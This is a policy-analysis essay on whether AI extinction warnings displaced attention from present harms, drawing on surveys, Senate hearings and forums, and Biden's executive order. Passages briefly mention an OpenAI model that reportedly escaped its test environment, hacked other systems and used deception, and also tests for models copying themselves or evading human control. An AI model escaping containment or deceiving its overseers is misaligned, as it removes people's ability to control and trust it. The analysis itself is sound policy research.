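Arvind Narayanan, who had argued in 2023 that extinction was not the urgent priority, responded to the paper that he had been wrong about distraction, though he had changed his mind more than a year earlier and for a different reason. He wrote that distraction might affect individual opinions or the coalitions that lobby governments. Since Biden's executive order, he had seen the safety and ethics coalitions benefit from each other, even though they were generally unwilling to work together. This is one observer's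 judgment and not a measurement, but it comes from a critic of the warnings and addresses the effect on coalitions, which could not be tested with headlines.

Later surveys show no sign that the warnings made the public indifferent to present harms. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that Californians' most widespread worries about AI included privacy, spam, misinformation and cybersecurity. In a survey of 1,330 American adults in February and March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 65 per cent thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans. Neither result shows how worried people would have been without the warnings.

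### Which warnings persuade people

Campaigners have a practical interest in whether extinction warnings move people at all. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, three for each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least compelling of four messages each time. Unlike the Zurich ratings, this method forces people to choose between messages.

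Messages about jobs scored highest, and messages about children also did well. Messages about existential risk ranked last overall and last or second-last in most demographic groups, although they ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Trippenbach and colleagues also found that internet searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low despite the pause letter, the extinction statement and the Bletchley Park summit. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots.

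The low public interest in extinction warnings suggests that they displace little concern about other issues, but this is only mildly reassuring for critics of the warnings. Inequality and mental health also scored poorly, and none of the six themes was discrimination, surveillance or the treatment of data workers. A campaign based on the results would focus on jobs and children, and the harms that Hanna and Bender write about might get no more attention than before. The test also compared messages with one another, so it can't show whether hearing about extinction makes a person care less about jobs.

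The researchers regard extinction as a serious risk, and they recommend talking about jobs and children partly because public pressure over these would create demand for rules that also reduce that risk. Engagious arrived at a similar strategy in *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). In July and August 2026, it ran focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who recorded their reactions to a script about AI risk. The version that worked best began with current problems such as jobs, privacy and harm to children, moved on to emerging dangers and then to catastrophe, and ended with proposals for regulation.

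In the first round, the script justified concern about catastrophe by citing warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment, hacked others and used deception, in an incident named after Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Participants found this much more persuasive and no longer saw talk of catastrophe as mere fearmongering. The groups were small and the aim was to find a message that would win support for regulation, so the findings are suggestive at best, but they count somewhat against the idea that executives' warnings are uniquely powerful, at least with the public.

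In these scripts, concern about present harms lends credibility to warnings about the future, which is roughly the reverse of distraction. However, the policies the scripts propose at the end are government testing of AI systems, incident reports from laboratories, a "kill switch", tighter export controls on chips, freedom for states to pass AI safety laws, and more say for citizens over data centres. Most of these are frontier-safety measures, and none would audit hiring software or limit police face matching. Someone worried about privacy could agree with the whole script and end up supporting policies that do little for privacy. Surveys of concern could not detect this kind of displacement, because the listener's concern about privacy need not fall.

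Live events can also shift opinion about extinction. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on the audience for a talk and a two-sided conversation at Harvard. Their median estimate of the probability that advanced AI would cause an existential catastrophe, if its development went unimpeded, rose from 50 to 70 per cent. The views of people who knew least about the subject beforehand changed the most. This audience was far from typical, since its members chose to attend and their median estimate was already 50 per cent, but an official who is new to AI and spends an evening with an expert might respond in a similar way. The result supports amplification but has no bearing on displacement.

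Even a real change in opinion may not lead to action. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. They showed some participants made-up political statements about AI, automation and the economy. A pessimistic statement about jobs raised the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points. Almost 43 per cent of all participants said they would sign a petition on the subject, but only about 3 per cent did so when given the chance. Similarly, concern about bias stayed stable in the Zurich experiments, but people with that concern may put very little pressure on anyone to address it.

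### Searches, followers and grants in 2023

Attention and money are closer than survey answers to what the critics care about. Swoboda and colleagues based part of their case on figures Erich Grunewald compiled in late 2023, within months of the extinction statement. Grunewald worked in AI governance and acknowledged that he was closer to the people who worry about existential risk than to their critics. He complained that both sides had asserted their answers without looking for evidence, and he described each strand of his own evidence as weak. One strand was policy, where he counted Biden's executive order as evidence against the distraction claim and the UK summit as weaker evidence for it.

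Google searches for most of the critics and their organisations held steady or rose during and after the surge of interest in extinction that spring. So did searches for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics". ChatGPT had made people more curious about AI in general, so Grunewald tried to separate the effect of that curiosity from the effect of interest in extinction. In his statistical model, he assumed that general interest in AI affects both interest in extinction and interest in a topic such as bias, and that interest in extinction may also affect interest in the topic. He also assumed that the other influences on each of them are unrelated to one another.

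On those assumptions, a rise of one standard deviation in interest in extinction raised searches for the Algorithmic Justice League by 0.3 standard deviations and for Emily Bender by 0.4, and lowered searches for copyright by 0.3. A change of 0.3 is modest, about the same as moving from the 50th percentile to the 62nd. For most topics, Grunewald could not distinguish the effect from zero. He concluded that interest in extinction had not reduced interest in present harms, with copyright as the one possible exception. But his estimate for "AI ethics" was also negative, at −0.1, with an interval from −0.24 to −0.02 that excludes zero. This points towards distraction, although the effect is tiny and actual searches for the term rose by a full standard deviation over the period.

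The assumption about unrelated influences is weak, as Grunewald acknowledged. A televised hearing that covered both extinction and discrimination would raise searches for both, and the model would wrongly show one causing the other. Searches for a person are also a doubtful measure of interest in that person's cause. A journalist writing about extinction in May 2023 might well have asked Bender for a rebuttal, and readers who then looked her up would not necessarily have learned anything about wage theft.

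Critics of the warnings also gained Twitter followers faster during and after that spring, and Bender, Narayanan and Meredith Whittaker each saw a sudden jump around that time. Becoming better known as opponents of extinction talk may have helped them raise other subjects, but follower counts can't show whether they used the attention that way.

Grants are stronger evidence, because an organisation can hire people with them. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, or about $114,000 a year. In August 2023, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, or about $443,000 a year. Ford's grants to DAIR, where Alex Hanna works, went from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. On 1 November 2023, ten American philanthropies announced that they would give more than $200 million for work on present harms, but did not specify over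 how long.

These figures make an immediate collapse in funding very implausible. They don't rule out a slower change, since foundations often take months to decide on a grant and some of the 2023 money may reflect decisions made before the warnings. Ford and the MacArthur Foundation, the other funder Grunewald examined, were also established supporters of this work. A donor without such commitments might be easier to divert, and grants it never made would not appear in Grunewald's table. The warnings may also have helped this work by persuading foundations that AI of every kind needed watching.

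### Surveys of officials

Trippenbach and colleagues point to research suggesting that when the public does not consider an issue pressing, elites and institutions mostly determine policy. If that holds for AI, officials' views matter more than those of survey panels. The most useful evidence comes from *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), which reports surveys of 524 elected officials of American counties, towns and townships in April and May 2022, and 504 in May and June 2023. The second survey began a week after news broke that Geoffrey Hinton had left Google and was still running when the extinction statement appeared.

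Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the share of officials who wanted government to regulate AI rose from 56 to 74 per cent, and among Republicans from 43 to 68 per cent. The share who expected AI's overall effect on the country up to 2100 to be negative rose from 35 to 55 per cent. Yet Hatz and colleagues found no statistically significant change in officials' expectations about any particular harm, including surveillance and discrimination, or in their support for any particular policy. Across both surveys, 52 per cent favoured auditing hiring software for bias and 55 per cent favoured stricter requirements for AI in judicial decisions.

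So officials grew more pessimistic about AI's distant future without losing interest in its present harms, contrary to a strong version of the distraction claim. But the margins of error are wide, partly because each official saw only five of the fifteen policy questions. In Hatz and colleagues' full regressions, Democrats' support for hiring audits rose by 0.03 on a scale from −2 to 2, with an interval from −0.31 to 0.37. Their support for rules on AI in parole and sentencing rose by 0.31, and their support for banning police facial recognition fell by 0.09, but both intervals include zero. The study could have missed a moderate fall in support for any one of these policies.

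The survey also has no measure of who had heard warnings of extinction, and it did not ask about extinction. ChatGPT came out between the two waves and could explain the new appetite for regulation without any help from Hinton or Altman. The two waves questioned different people, too. Most of these officials expected no decisions about AI in the next few years, and a township supervisor in Ohio is an unlikely guest at a dinner with the head of OpenAI. (The money for the survey came from the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on existential risk. The researchers filed their analysis plan in advance, which limits how much a funder's preferences could matter.)

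Attempts to measure what more powerful officials think have concentrated on the future. *What Washington Says About AGI* used one AI model to research every member of Congress and another to score them on belief in very powerful AI, concern about existential risk and concern about competition with China. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) describes a survey by the Institute for Security and Technology that asked how national security professionals weigh risks such as losing control of advanced AI against the strategic need to use it. To study displacement, a researcher would also need to score the same people on present harms, and to do so more than once.

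An experiment on legislators is feasible, because two political scientists have already run one on a different topic. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes how they emailed all of the roughly 7,300 state legislators in the United States about AI in late 2021, inviting them to a webinar. They randomly assigned each legislator one of six versions of the email. Some versions told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a faulty facial recognition match, or growing competition with China. Legislators who received a story were 30 per cent more likely to click on a link or sign up than those who received only basic information about the organisation behind the emails. Social and ethical themes engaged legislators as much as economic and geopolitical ones did, regardless of party.

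This shows that a story about a present harm could interest legislators about as much as a story about national rivalry. None of the emails mentioned extinction, and they were sent more than a year before the warnings of 2023. But the same design would be a good way to test the distraction claim. A researcher could send some legislators a warning about extinction and others a neutral message, wait a week, and then invite all of them to a briefing on hiring discrimination. If fewer of the first group attended, their behavior would be evidence that the warning had displaced concern about present harms.

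The same two researchers and a colleague also questioned 129 state legislative offices between late 2021 and early 2022, and studied how three states had passed AI laws since 2019. Their paper, *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026), found that Democrats and Republicans often cooperated on AI in those years, partly because neither party had yet claimed the issue. Only about 2 per cent of the offices contacted took part, but the survey is a rare record of legislators' views from before the alarm about extinction. Cooperation later became harder, which the paper attributes to better-coordinated lobbying, AI becoming tied to subjects on which the parties already disagreed, and proposals for tougher rules. Any of these could have stopped a bill on discrimination after 2022, even without talk of extinction risk.

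## The US Senate's AI hearings and forums, 2023 to 2024

In 2023, US senators questioned Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, at a public hearing. They then invited him, the heads of other AI companies and many others to a series of closed meetings. In May 2024 the four senators who ran the meetings published a plan for legislation.

### Altman's testimony

Altman testified to a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee on 16 May 2023, two weeks before the extinction statement appeared. The other witnesses were Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had signed the pause letter. Thirteen senators questioned them for nearly three hours. The official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), shows that nobody used the word "extinction".

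The idea that AI might end humanity came up directly only twice, both times from a senator. Richard Blumenthal, the chair, read out Altman's earlier remark that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of the effect on jobs, his own "biggest nightmare". Altman talked about jobs without correcting him. Marcus pointed out that Altman had still not named his worst fear, and Altman replied that the industry might "cause significant harm to the world", without saying how. Later, John Kennedy asked the witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community could use the technology to kill everyone, and to say what rules they would make.

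The senators spent far more time on harms that AI was already causing or soon might:

- **Elections.** Josh Hawley asked whether campaigns or foreign governments could use language models to manipulate voters, and Altman called this one of his areas of greatest concern. Amy Klobuchar's staff had asked ChatGPT for a tweet about queues at a polling place in Minnesota, and it had sent voters to an invented address.
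- **Copyright.** Marsha Blackburn had got ChatGPT to write a song in the style of Garth Brooks. She asked Altman to promise not to train models on artists' work without their consent. He said that creators should benefit from the technology, but he made no such promise.
- **Privacy.** Altman told Jon Ossoff that a national privacy law would be good and that people should be able to keep their data out of training.
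- **Jobs.** Altman expected GPT-4 to automate some jobs away entirely, but he was optimistic about the ones that would replace them.
- **Bias.** Alex Padilla asked how well the models served people who speak languages other than English, and warned that an undiverse workforce could build tools that worsened inequality.

Towards the end, Marcus remarked that they had "hardly talked at all about long-term risk". Altman agreed that they had spent most of the time on current risks and said this was appropriate, though he wanted senators to discuss more capable systems too. Hawley then read out his own list of dangers: lost jobs, invaded privacy, manipulated behaviour, manipulated opinions and degraded elections.

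This is hard to reconcile with the idea that Altman raised extinction risk to change the subject. However, his proposals focused more on the future than his answers about harm did. He told Kennedy that he would create an agency to license the most capable models, require tests for dangerous abilities such as a model copying itself and escaping onto the internet, and bring in independent auditors. He told Mazie Hirono that licensing was meant for when AI approached artificial general intelligence (AGI), not for the models of the day. AGI is usually understood as AI that can match people at most intellectual work.

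Lindsey Graham enthusiastically supported the idea of a licence, and Peter Welch said Congress absolutely had to have an agency. Altman may therefore have influenced senators more by the remedy he proposed than by any fear he expressed. But Welch had introduced a bill for a digital regulator the year before, and Marcus, who was not an industry ally, also wanted an agency.

Montgomery disagreed with both of them. She wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI, for instance by making companies test high-risk systems for bias, and she did not want a new agency to delay rules on "real risks right now". When Welch asked what could go wrong with an agency, she named the danger of not holding companies accountable for harms they were already causing. Her answer, given on behalf of a large technology company, is close to the distraction claim. IBM had its own interests, since rules on uses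 fall on businesses that deploy AI as well as those that develop it.

Altman may have had more influence than the transcript shows, because he had also met senators privately. Blumenthal mentioned one of these conversations just before saying that the dangers of more capable AI "may be closer than a lot of people appreciate". This is some evidence of amplification, although Blumenthal may have held that view before he met Altman.

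### Nine closed forums

Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, thought committee hearings were too slow for AI. In June 2023 he announced a series of "AI Insight Forums", which he hosted with fellow Democrat Martin Heinrich and Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young. *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker* (Miller, 2023) records that Schumer's original list had ten subjects, including "guarding against doomsday scenarios".

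The four hosts called themselves the Senate AI Working Group. According to their own record, they held nine forums, one of them on extreme risk. The table uses that record's list of participants. The last column depends on a rough judgment about which organisations count.

| Date in 2023 | Subject | People listed | From unions | Civil rights and civil liberties groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 September | Inaugural forum | 31 | 3 | Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, UnidosUS |
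| 24 October | Innovation | 21 | 1 | NAACP, Center for Democracy and Technology |
| 1 November | Workforce | 15 | 5 | None |
| 1 November | High-impact uses, such as lending and health care | 16 | 1 | National Fair Housing Alliance, Urban League |
| 8 November | Elections and democracy | 18 | 0 | Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, National Coalition on Black Civic Participation, Anti-Defamation League, Brennan Center |
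| 8 November | Privacy and liability | 16 | 1 | Color of Change, AI for the People, Center for Democracy and Technology |
| 29 November | Transparency and copyright | 19 | 3 | None |
| 6 December | AI risks, including doomsday scenarios | 17 | 1 | None |
| 6 December | National security | 21 | 1 | American Civil Liberties Union, Brennan Center |

Miller gives 22 participants for the first forum, not 31. The higher figure probably includes deputies. Axios' *Tech CEOs descend on Washington for AI forum* (2023) reports that Schumer asked guests who could stay only for the morning to have a senior deputy present. Counting one person from each organisation (and Bill Gates separately from Microsoft) gives 22.

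Industry was the largest group but not a majority, with 44 of the first 108 participants by Miller's count. Nearly 40 came from civil society, which here includes unions and think tanks of both left and right, and 14 came from universities.

The first forum was much more lopsided. About 60 per cent of the participants were well-known figures from large technology companies, among them Altman, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. More than 65 senators came, but they could not ask questions, and the hosts excluded the press. Elizabeth Warren, who attended, called closed sessions for technology giants a "terrible precedent". The forum is a good example for critics who complain that executives dominate the debate, since it had the most corporate guest list and by far the largest audience of senators. But the reported subjects were elections, high-risk uses, jobs, national security and privacy, so the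 executives did not need to talk about extinction to be invited.

At a later forum on high-impact uses of AI, companies promoting their products took time from discussion of present harms, although the meeting was not about extinction. The forum was the obvious place to discuss discrimination, and some participants did. Arvind Narayanan told senators that some AI products, such as software that judges job applicants from video, may not work for anyone, regardless of whether they are biased. But sixteen people shared two hours. Several told Miller that Hoan Ton-That, the head of the facial recognition company Clearview AI, got a notable share of that time, and representatives of financial companies talked at length about the benefits of AI in banking. Dominique Harrison, a racial equity consultant, wanted to say more about unfair lending algorithms but never got another turn.

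At the forum on national security, Schumer mentioned China or the Chinese eight times in opening remarks of about 450 words. He put his first questions to Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who asked for more government money to speed up military AI. Only two of the 21 participants came from civil liberties groups. Patrick Toomey of the American Civil Liberties Union warned that agencies were adopting AI faster than anyone was writing enforceable safeguards. At this forum, rivalry with China drew attention away from present harms, as critics say extinction warnings do.

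### The forum on doomsday scenarios

The eighth forum provides the best direct evidence of what senators heard about catastrophe. In *Senator Schumer Opening Statement Eighth AI Insight Forum*, Schumer (2023) recalled the pause letter and asked whether AI could help someone create a deadly new pathogen or surpass the most intelligent people. He said the aim was "not to cause panic". So the warnings of that spring reached the Senate's agenda, though Schumer cited the letter that criticised the leading laboratories and not the extinction statement that Altman signed.

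Schumer gave each of the seventeen participants thirty seconds to state their "p(doom)" and "p(hope)", their probabilities that AGI would turn out disastrously or well. Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit long concerned with extinction, gave a p(doom) in double digits. Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, compared the risk to that of physicists making a black hole in a particle accelerator. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and a leading signatory of the pause letter, rejected the question because, he said, people will decide how AI turns out and are not "just trying to predict the weather".

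Russell told Miller that several participants had answered zero, and that they were almost exactly the people with a financial interest in AI. If he was right, most of the industry's representatives used their thirty seconds to play down the danger, which counts against the simple claim that the industry amplifies it. But Russell is not a neutral witness, and he did not name the people he meant. OpenAI and Anthropic each sent a representative, whose answers may have differed from those of the venture capitalists.

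Participants discussed present harms even at this forum. Okezue Bell, president of the technology group Fidutam, told Miller that they argued over whether AGI should be the main worry, and that many thought dealing with near-term problems would help prevent long-term ones. Fidutam gave discrimination and disinformation as examples of near-term problems. Janet Haven, who directs the research institute Data & Society, and Amanda Ballantyne of the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, also attended. No civil rights organisation did, which supports the critics' fear that a focus on catastrophe changes who counts as an expert. But none attended the forums on the workforce and copyright either, so the focus on extreme risk can hardly be the only reason for their absence.

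Apart from the hosts, only two senators attended any of the session, while five attended part of that day's session on national security. According to the Washington Examiner's *‘Doomsday’ artificial intelligence*, Schumer told reporters that the panellists had taken a calmer approach than many of the experts who had warned the public. The session lasted two hours and drew six senators, including the hosts, so it was only a small diversion from a programme that had already covered jobs, lending, elections, privacy and copyright.

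### The May 2024 roadmap

The four senators who hosted the forums published their conclusions on 15 May 2024 in a 31-page document, *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*, which Miller, Lennett and Hendrix (2024) covered in *US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap*. It makes non-binding suggestions to Senate committees. Its most definite figure is the annual spending the senators wanted for AI innovation outside defence, at least $32 billion. IAPP's *U.S. Senate AI working group releases roadmap* found few calls in the document for explicit restrictions on the technology.

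On present harms, the Senate AI Working Group was firmest about privacy and sexual images. It supported a strong federal privacy law, and it asked committees to write legislation against AI-generated images of child abuse and to consider legislation against other harmful deepfakes. It suggested considering a ban on social scoring, the rating of citizens by their behaviour. On elections, it mostly encouraged companies to label AI-generated content and adopt safeguards voluntarily. On copyright, it asked committees to consider whether to require developers to disclose their training data. For workers, it favoured retraining and better statistics on automation.

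Its language on discrimination was weaker. The senators wrote that existing civil rights law should apply to AI and that committees should look for gaps in it. They acknowledged that "some have concerns" about biased effects and asked committees to explore how AI affects different groups "both positively and negatively". Facial recognition had been a major topic at the fourth forum, but the recommendations do not mention it, so they do not address cases like Alain Vizcay Osorio's.

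The recommendations on extreme risk were about as tentative. The senators encouraged companies to test their systems and not to release any that fell short of industry standards. They asked committees to work out when the government should require a test before release, to define AGI, and to estimate how likely it was and how dangerous it would be. They also wanted money for the new US AI Safety Institute and for work on the threat of AI-assisted chemical and biological weapons. They did not recommend a licensing agency, which had been Altman's main proposal a year earlier.

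In Tech Policy Press' *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation*, Spencer Overton, a law professor at George Washington University, objected that the word "bias" occurs only three times in the report, twice in the appendix. Word counts are crude evidence of distraction. The recommendations mention AGI six times, but five of those are in a single paragraph that stresses how uncertain the subject is, and the count for "bias" leaves out passages on civil rights and discrimination that use other words. Overton did not blame talk of extinction. He thought the senators had treated deepfake advertisements against politicians as a greater threat than bias that could deny millions of people fair treatment at work. Deepfakes are also a present harm, though one that threatens senators personally.

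A coalition of civil society groups responded with a shadow report, *Put the Public in the Driver's Seat*. The coalition's main complaint was that the senators had listened too much to industry and proposed too little enforceable regulation. This accusation of corporate influence would apply even if nobody at the forums had mentioned extinction.

The four senators, two Democrats and two Republicans, set out to identify "areas of consensus", which explains much of the weakness in their recommendations. Anything that divided the parties was likely to come out vague or be left out. At the workforce forum, Claude Cummings Jr., president of the Communications Workers of America, called for a ban on abusive surveillance at work and a right to appeal to a human against decisions made by AI, but the recommendations include neither. In November 2023 Young had said he expected labour to be among the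 most divisive subjects. This suggests that the proposals were left out because of ordinary party disagreement, not because talk of extinction risk displaced them.

### What Congress enacted

In late November 2023 Schumer said that legislation was "months, not days, not years" away, and he made elections one of his highest priorities. Senators already had bills on several present harms. Klobuchar had introduced one to require labels on political advertisements with AI-generated images and another to ban deceptive AI depictions of federal candidates. Chris Coons and three colleagues had drafted protections for performers' voices and likenesses. Hawley and Blumenthal wanted to clarify that Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what users post, does not protect generative AI. None of these proposals, nor any comprehensive AI statute, had become law by August 2025, as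 Werner (2024) notes in an update to *Group of U.S. Senators Unveils Comprehensive Policy Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence*.

The main exception to Congress's inaction on AI addressed a present harm. The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. Congress had imposed no comparable duty on the developers of frontier models, and in 2026 the heads of AI companies were still calling for federal legislation. The warnings of 2023 had produced very little law on frontier safety, if that was their aim.

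If warnings about extinction had largely displaced work on present harms, we would expect Congress to have acted on extreme risk and neglected the rest, which is the reverse of what happened. The warnings could still have displaced some of that work. Without them, Congress might have passed Klobuchar's bills or a law on biased hiring software.

Congress's record on data privacy suggests that it would probably have done little about present harms even without the alarm about extinction, which left little for the alarm to displace. In 2022, before most of the warnings, a House committee approved a comprehensive privacy bill with overwhelming support from both parties, but Congress did not enact it. Coons admitted at Altman's hearing that Congress had failed on privacy even though industry was asking for rules, and several of his colleagues said it had also failed on social media. Critics could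 reply that ChatGPT gave Congress an unusual chance to do better, but senators mostly used that chance to discuss jobs, elections, privacy and copyright, and they still passed almost nothing on these issues.

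## President Biden's executive order on AI

On 30 October 2023, while senators were holding their forums, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which gave federal agencies instructions on subjects from biological weapons to tenant screening. A president can issue an executive order without a vote in Congress, but the next president can revoke it the same way. Opponents of the distraction claim, including Swoboda and colleagues, often cite this order because it devoted several sections to present harms even though Biden signed it five months after the extinction statement.

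### The baseline from 2022

Biden's officials had developed much of their approach to present harms before ChatGPT was released. The *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022), a white paper from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, set out that approach in five principles. Automated systems should be safe and effective, avoid discrimination, and protect people's data. People should know when such a system affects them and be able to take a problem to a human being. The principles covered any automated system that could meaningfully affect someone's rights, opportunities or access to services, however simple the technology.

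The Blueprint had no legal force. Its disclaimer states that it is not government policy and that even federal agencies need not comply. But in MeriTalk's *White House Issues Blueprint for AI Bill of Rights*, a White House official says that over a dozen agencies were taking steps that day, including a crackdown on employers who used discriminatory hiring algorithms.

Congress, meanwhile, wanted rules for the government's own use of AI. Friedler and Selbst (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, recount that a 2020 law told the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how federal agencies run themselves, to write guidance that would guard against bias. OMB had still not done so in 2022, when Congress passed a second law repeating the instruction. On 4 May 2023 the White House announced that a draft would appear later that year. This was six weeks after the pause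 letter but almost four weeks before the extinction statement. (Sorelle Friedler helped to write the Blueprint and contributed to the guidance, so the article is partly an insider's account.)

### Reports from the largest developers

The order mainly demanded information from AI companies. Biden gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from any company developing a "dual-use foundation model". The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), defines this as a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) that is good at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples are helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks, and using deception to evade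 human control. The last example is the closest the order comes to the usual account of rogue AI.

Companies had to report what training they were doing or planning, who held the finished model's parameters, and how the parameters were protected from theft. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for flaws and dangerous behaviour. Until the government wrote guidance on such tests, the results had to cover biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, influence over real or virtual events, and self-replication. Altman had suggested to senators in May that the government test whether models could copy themselves. The order's resemblance to his suggestion is slight evidence of amplification, but people outside the industry wanted such tests too.

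The reporting requirements applied to any model above a provisional threshold of 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training, or 10²³ if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations per second also had to report them. At full capacity, a cluster of that minimum size would reach the general threshold in 10⁶ seconds, or about eleven and a half days, though it would take longer in practice because clusters run well below their theoretical maximum. Few companies could afford training on this scale, and an ordinary face-matching program would fall far below the threshold.

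These duties were fairly light. A company that reported alarming test results could still release its model, because the order did not create the kind of licensing scheme Altman had proposed and gave officials no new power to stop a training run. Biden also told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models that might be useful for cyberattacks.

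### Instructions on present harms

The order covered present harms much more widely than extinction risk. Of its eight guiding principles, one concerns safety and security, while four concern workers, civil rights, consumers and privacy.

The Secretary of Labor had 180 days to publish best practices for employers on job losses, working conditions and the data they collect about staff. Other agencies only had to consider encouraging employers to follow them. The Labor Department also had to issue guidance making clear that employers who monitor staff with AI must still pay them for all the hours they work. This is close to Hanna and Bender's complaint about wage theft through management software.

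On civil rights, Biden gave the Attorney General a year to report on the use of AI in criminal justice, including sentencing, parole, police surveillance and crime prediction, and to recommend safeguards and limits. These recommendations might have helped someone like Alain Vizcay Osorio, but the police in Florence, Kentucky, would have been free to ignore them. The Labor Department had to publish guidance on discrimination in hiring by federal contractors, and the housing department had to publish guidance on discrimination in tenant screening. The Agriculture Department had to advise states on automated benefit decisions, so that applicants could appeal to a human reviewer and officials could audit how the system made its decisions.

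The sections on consumers and privacy mostly called for plans, research and guidance. One of the more practical instructions was for the health department to set up a programme to track clinical errors caused by AI, including harm from bias. Another was for OMB to examine the personal information that agencies buy from data brokers.

Much of the order's wording on business was weaker still. Its definition of "agency" excludes independent regulators, over which the president has less control, so Biden encouraged them to act rather than instructing them to. For example, the order encouraged two financial regulators to consider requiring lenders to check their models for bias.

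| Whom it concerned | What the order did | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Developers of the largest models | Told the Commerce Department to require reports on training, security and dangerous abilities | Binding on companies |
| Cloud companies with foreign customers | Told the Commerce Department to propose reporting rules | Binding only after further rulemaking |
| Federal agencies that use AI | Told OMB to set minimum practices | Binding on agencies |
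| Employers and landlords | Told departments to publish guidance | Advisory, though existing law still applied |
| Lenders | Encouraged regulators to consider requiring bias checks | None unless regulators acted |
| State and local police | Told the Attorney General to recommend safeguards | Advisory |

A critic could fairly say that the order's clearest new duties on companies all concerned security and severe risks. *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policies, classes the order as applying mainly to government and not to the private sector, which is certainly true of its provisions on present harms.

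But the difference in force probably reflects Biden's legal powers more than his priorities. The reporting duties relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets presidents make demands on industry for national defence. Biden had no comparable law that let him make every employer audit its hiring software. Discrimination laws also already applied to employers and landlords, and the guidance was meant to explain how those laws applied to AI. The limits still mattered to people harmed by AI systems, because the order's final section states that it creates no right that a person could enforce in court against the government.

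### How critics of the extinction warnings reacted

That same month, Joy Buolamwini had complained that putting hypothetical existential harms above existing ones diverts resources and legislators' attention. Yet she was pleased with the order and called it "quite comprehensive". Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor thought the order was, on balance, good news for openness in AI, which strict limits on publishing models would have threatened. *Scientific American* noted some limitations but reported that every expert it consulted considered the order a meaningful step forward.

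Some people who focused on present harms criticised the order for concentrating too much on how people use AI and too little on the data and methods companies use to build it. Others expected it to be hard to enforce. Neither group complained that extinction risk had crowded out present harms. The first complaint is almost the opposite of what we would expect if the distraction claim were true, since these critics wanted more attention to development. But both groups were reacting to the order's text, before agencies had carried out most of it.

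### The 2024 memo on government AI

The Office of Management and Budget released a 26-page draft of its guidance two days after Biden signed the order, so its staff must have been working on it for some time. The final version, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), came out on 28 March, 150 days after the order, the deadline Biden had set.

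The memo imposed duties on agencies according to what they used AI for. A system was "rights-impacting" if its output was a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on someone's civil rights, privacy, equal opportunities or access to services. The memo presumed that certain uses qualified, including law enforcement risk scores and software that detects student cheating. A second category, "safety-impacting", covered threats to life, the environment and critical infrastructure, and included the medical functions of devices. Despite its name, this category applied to the government's own use of AI, not to the development of frontier models.

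Before using a system in either category, an agency had to test it in realistic conditions and show that it would bring the expected benefits with its risks under control. For rights-impacting systems, the agency also had to reduce discriminatory disparities, notify people when a decision went against them, and maintain ways to opt out. Where practicable, it had to let people appeal those decisions to a human. An agency that had not met the requirements by 1 December 2024 had to stop using the system unless it had obtained an extension or waiver.

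This was a stronger kind of rule than the one for frontier developers, who only had to file reports. It also covered much simpler technology. Friedler and Selbst stress that no system was too simple to count, and mention a logistic regression (a basic statistical formula) that the Department of Veterans Affairs uses to estimate patients' risks. Such a formula can affect a veteran's care, but a computing threshold of 10²⁶ operations would never cover it.

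Much of the OMB memo came from the Blueprint. Friedler and Selbst find that the two documents have matching definitions of which effects on people matter and share whole phrases about testing. Within 18 months of the Blueprint's release, OMB had turned its nonbinding principles into requirements for federal agencies.

### How far agencies and companies complied

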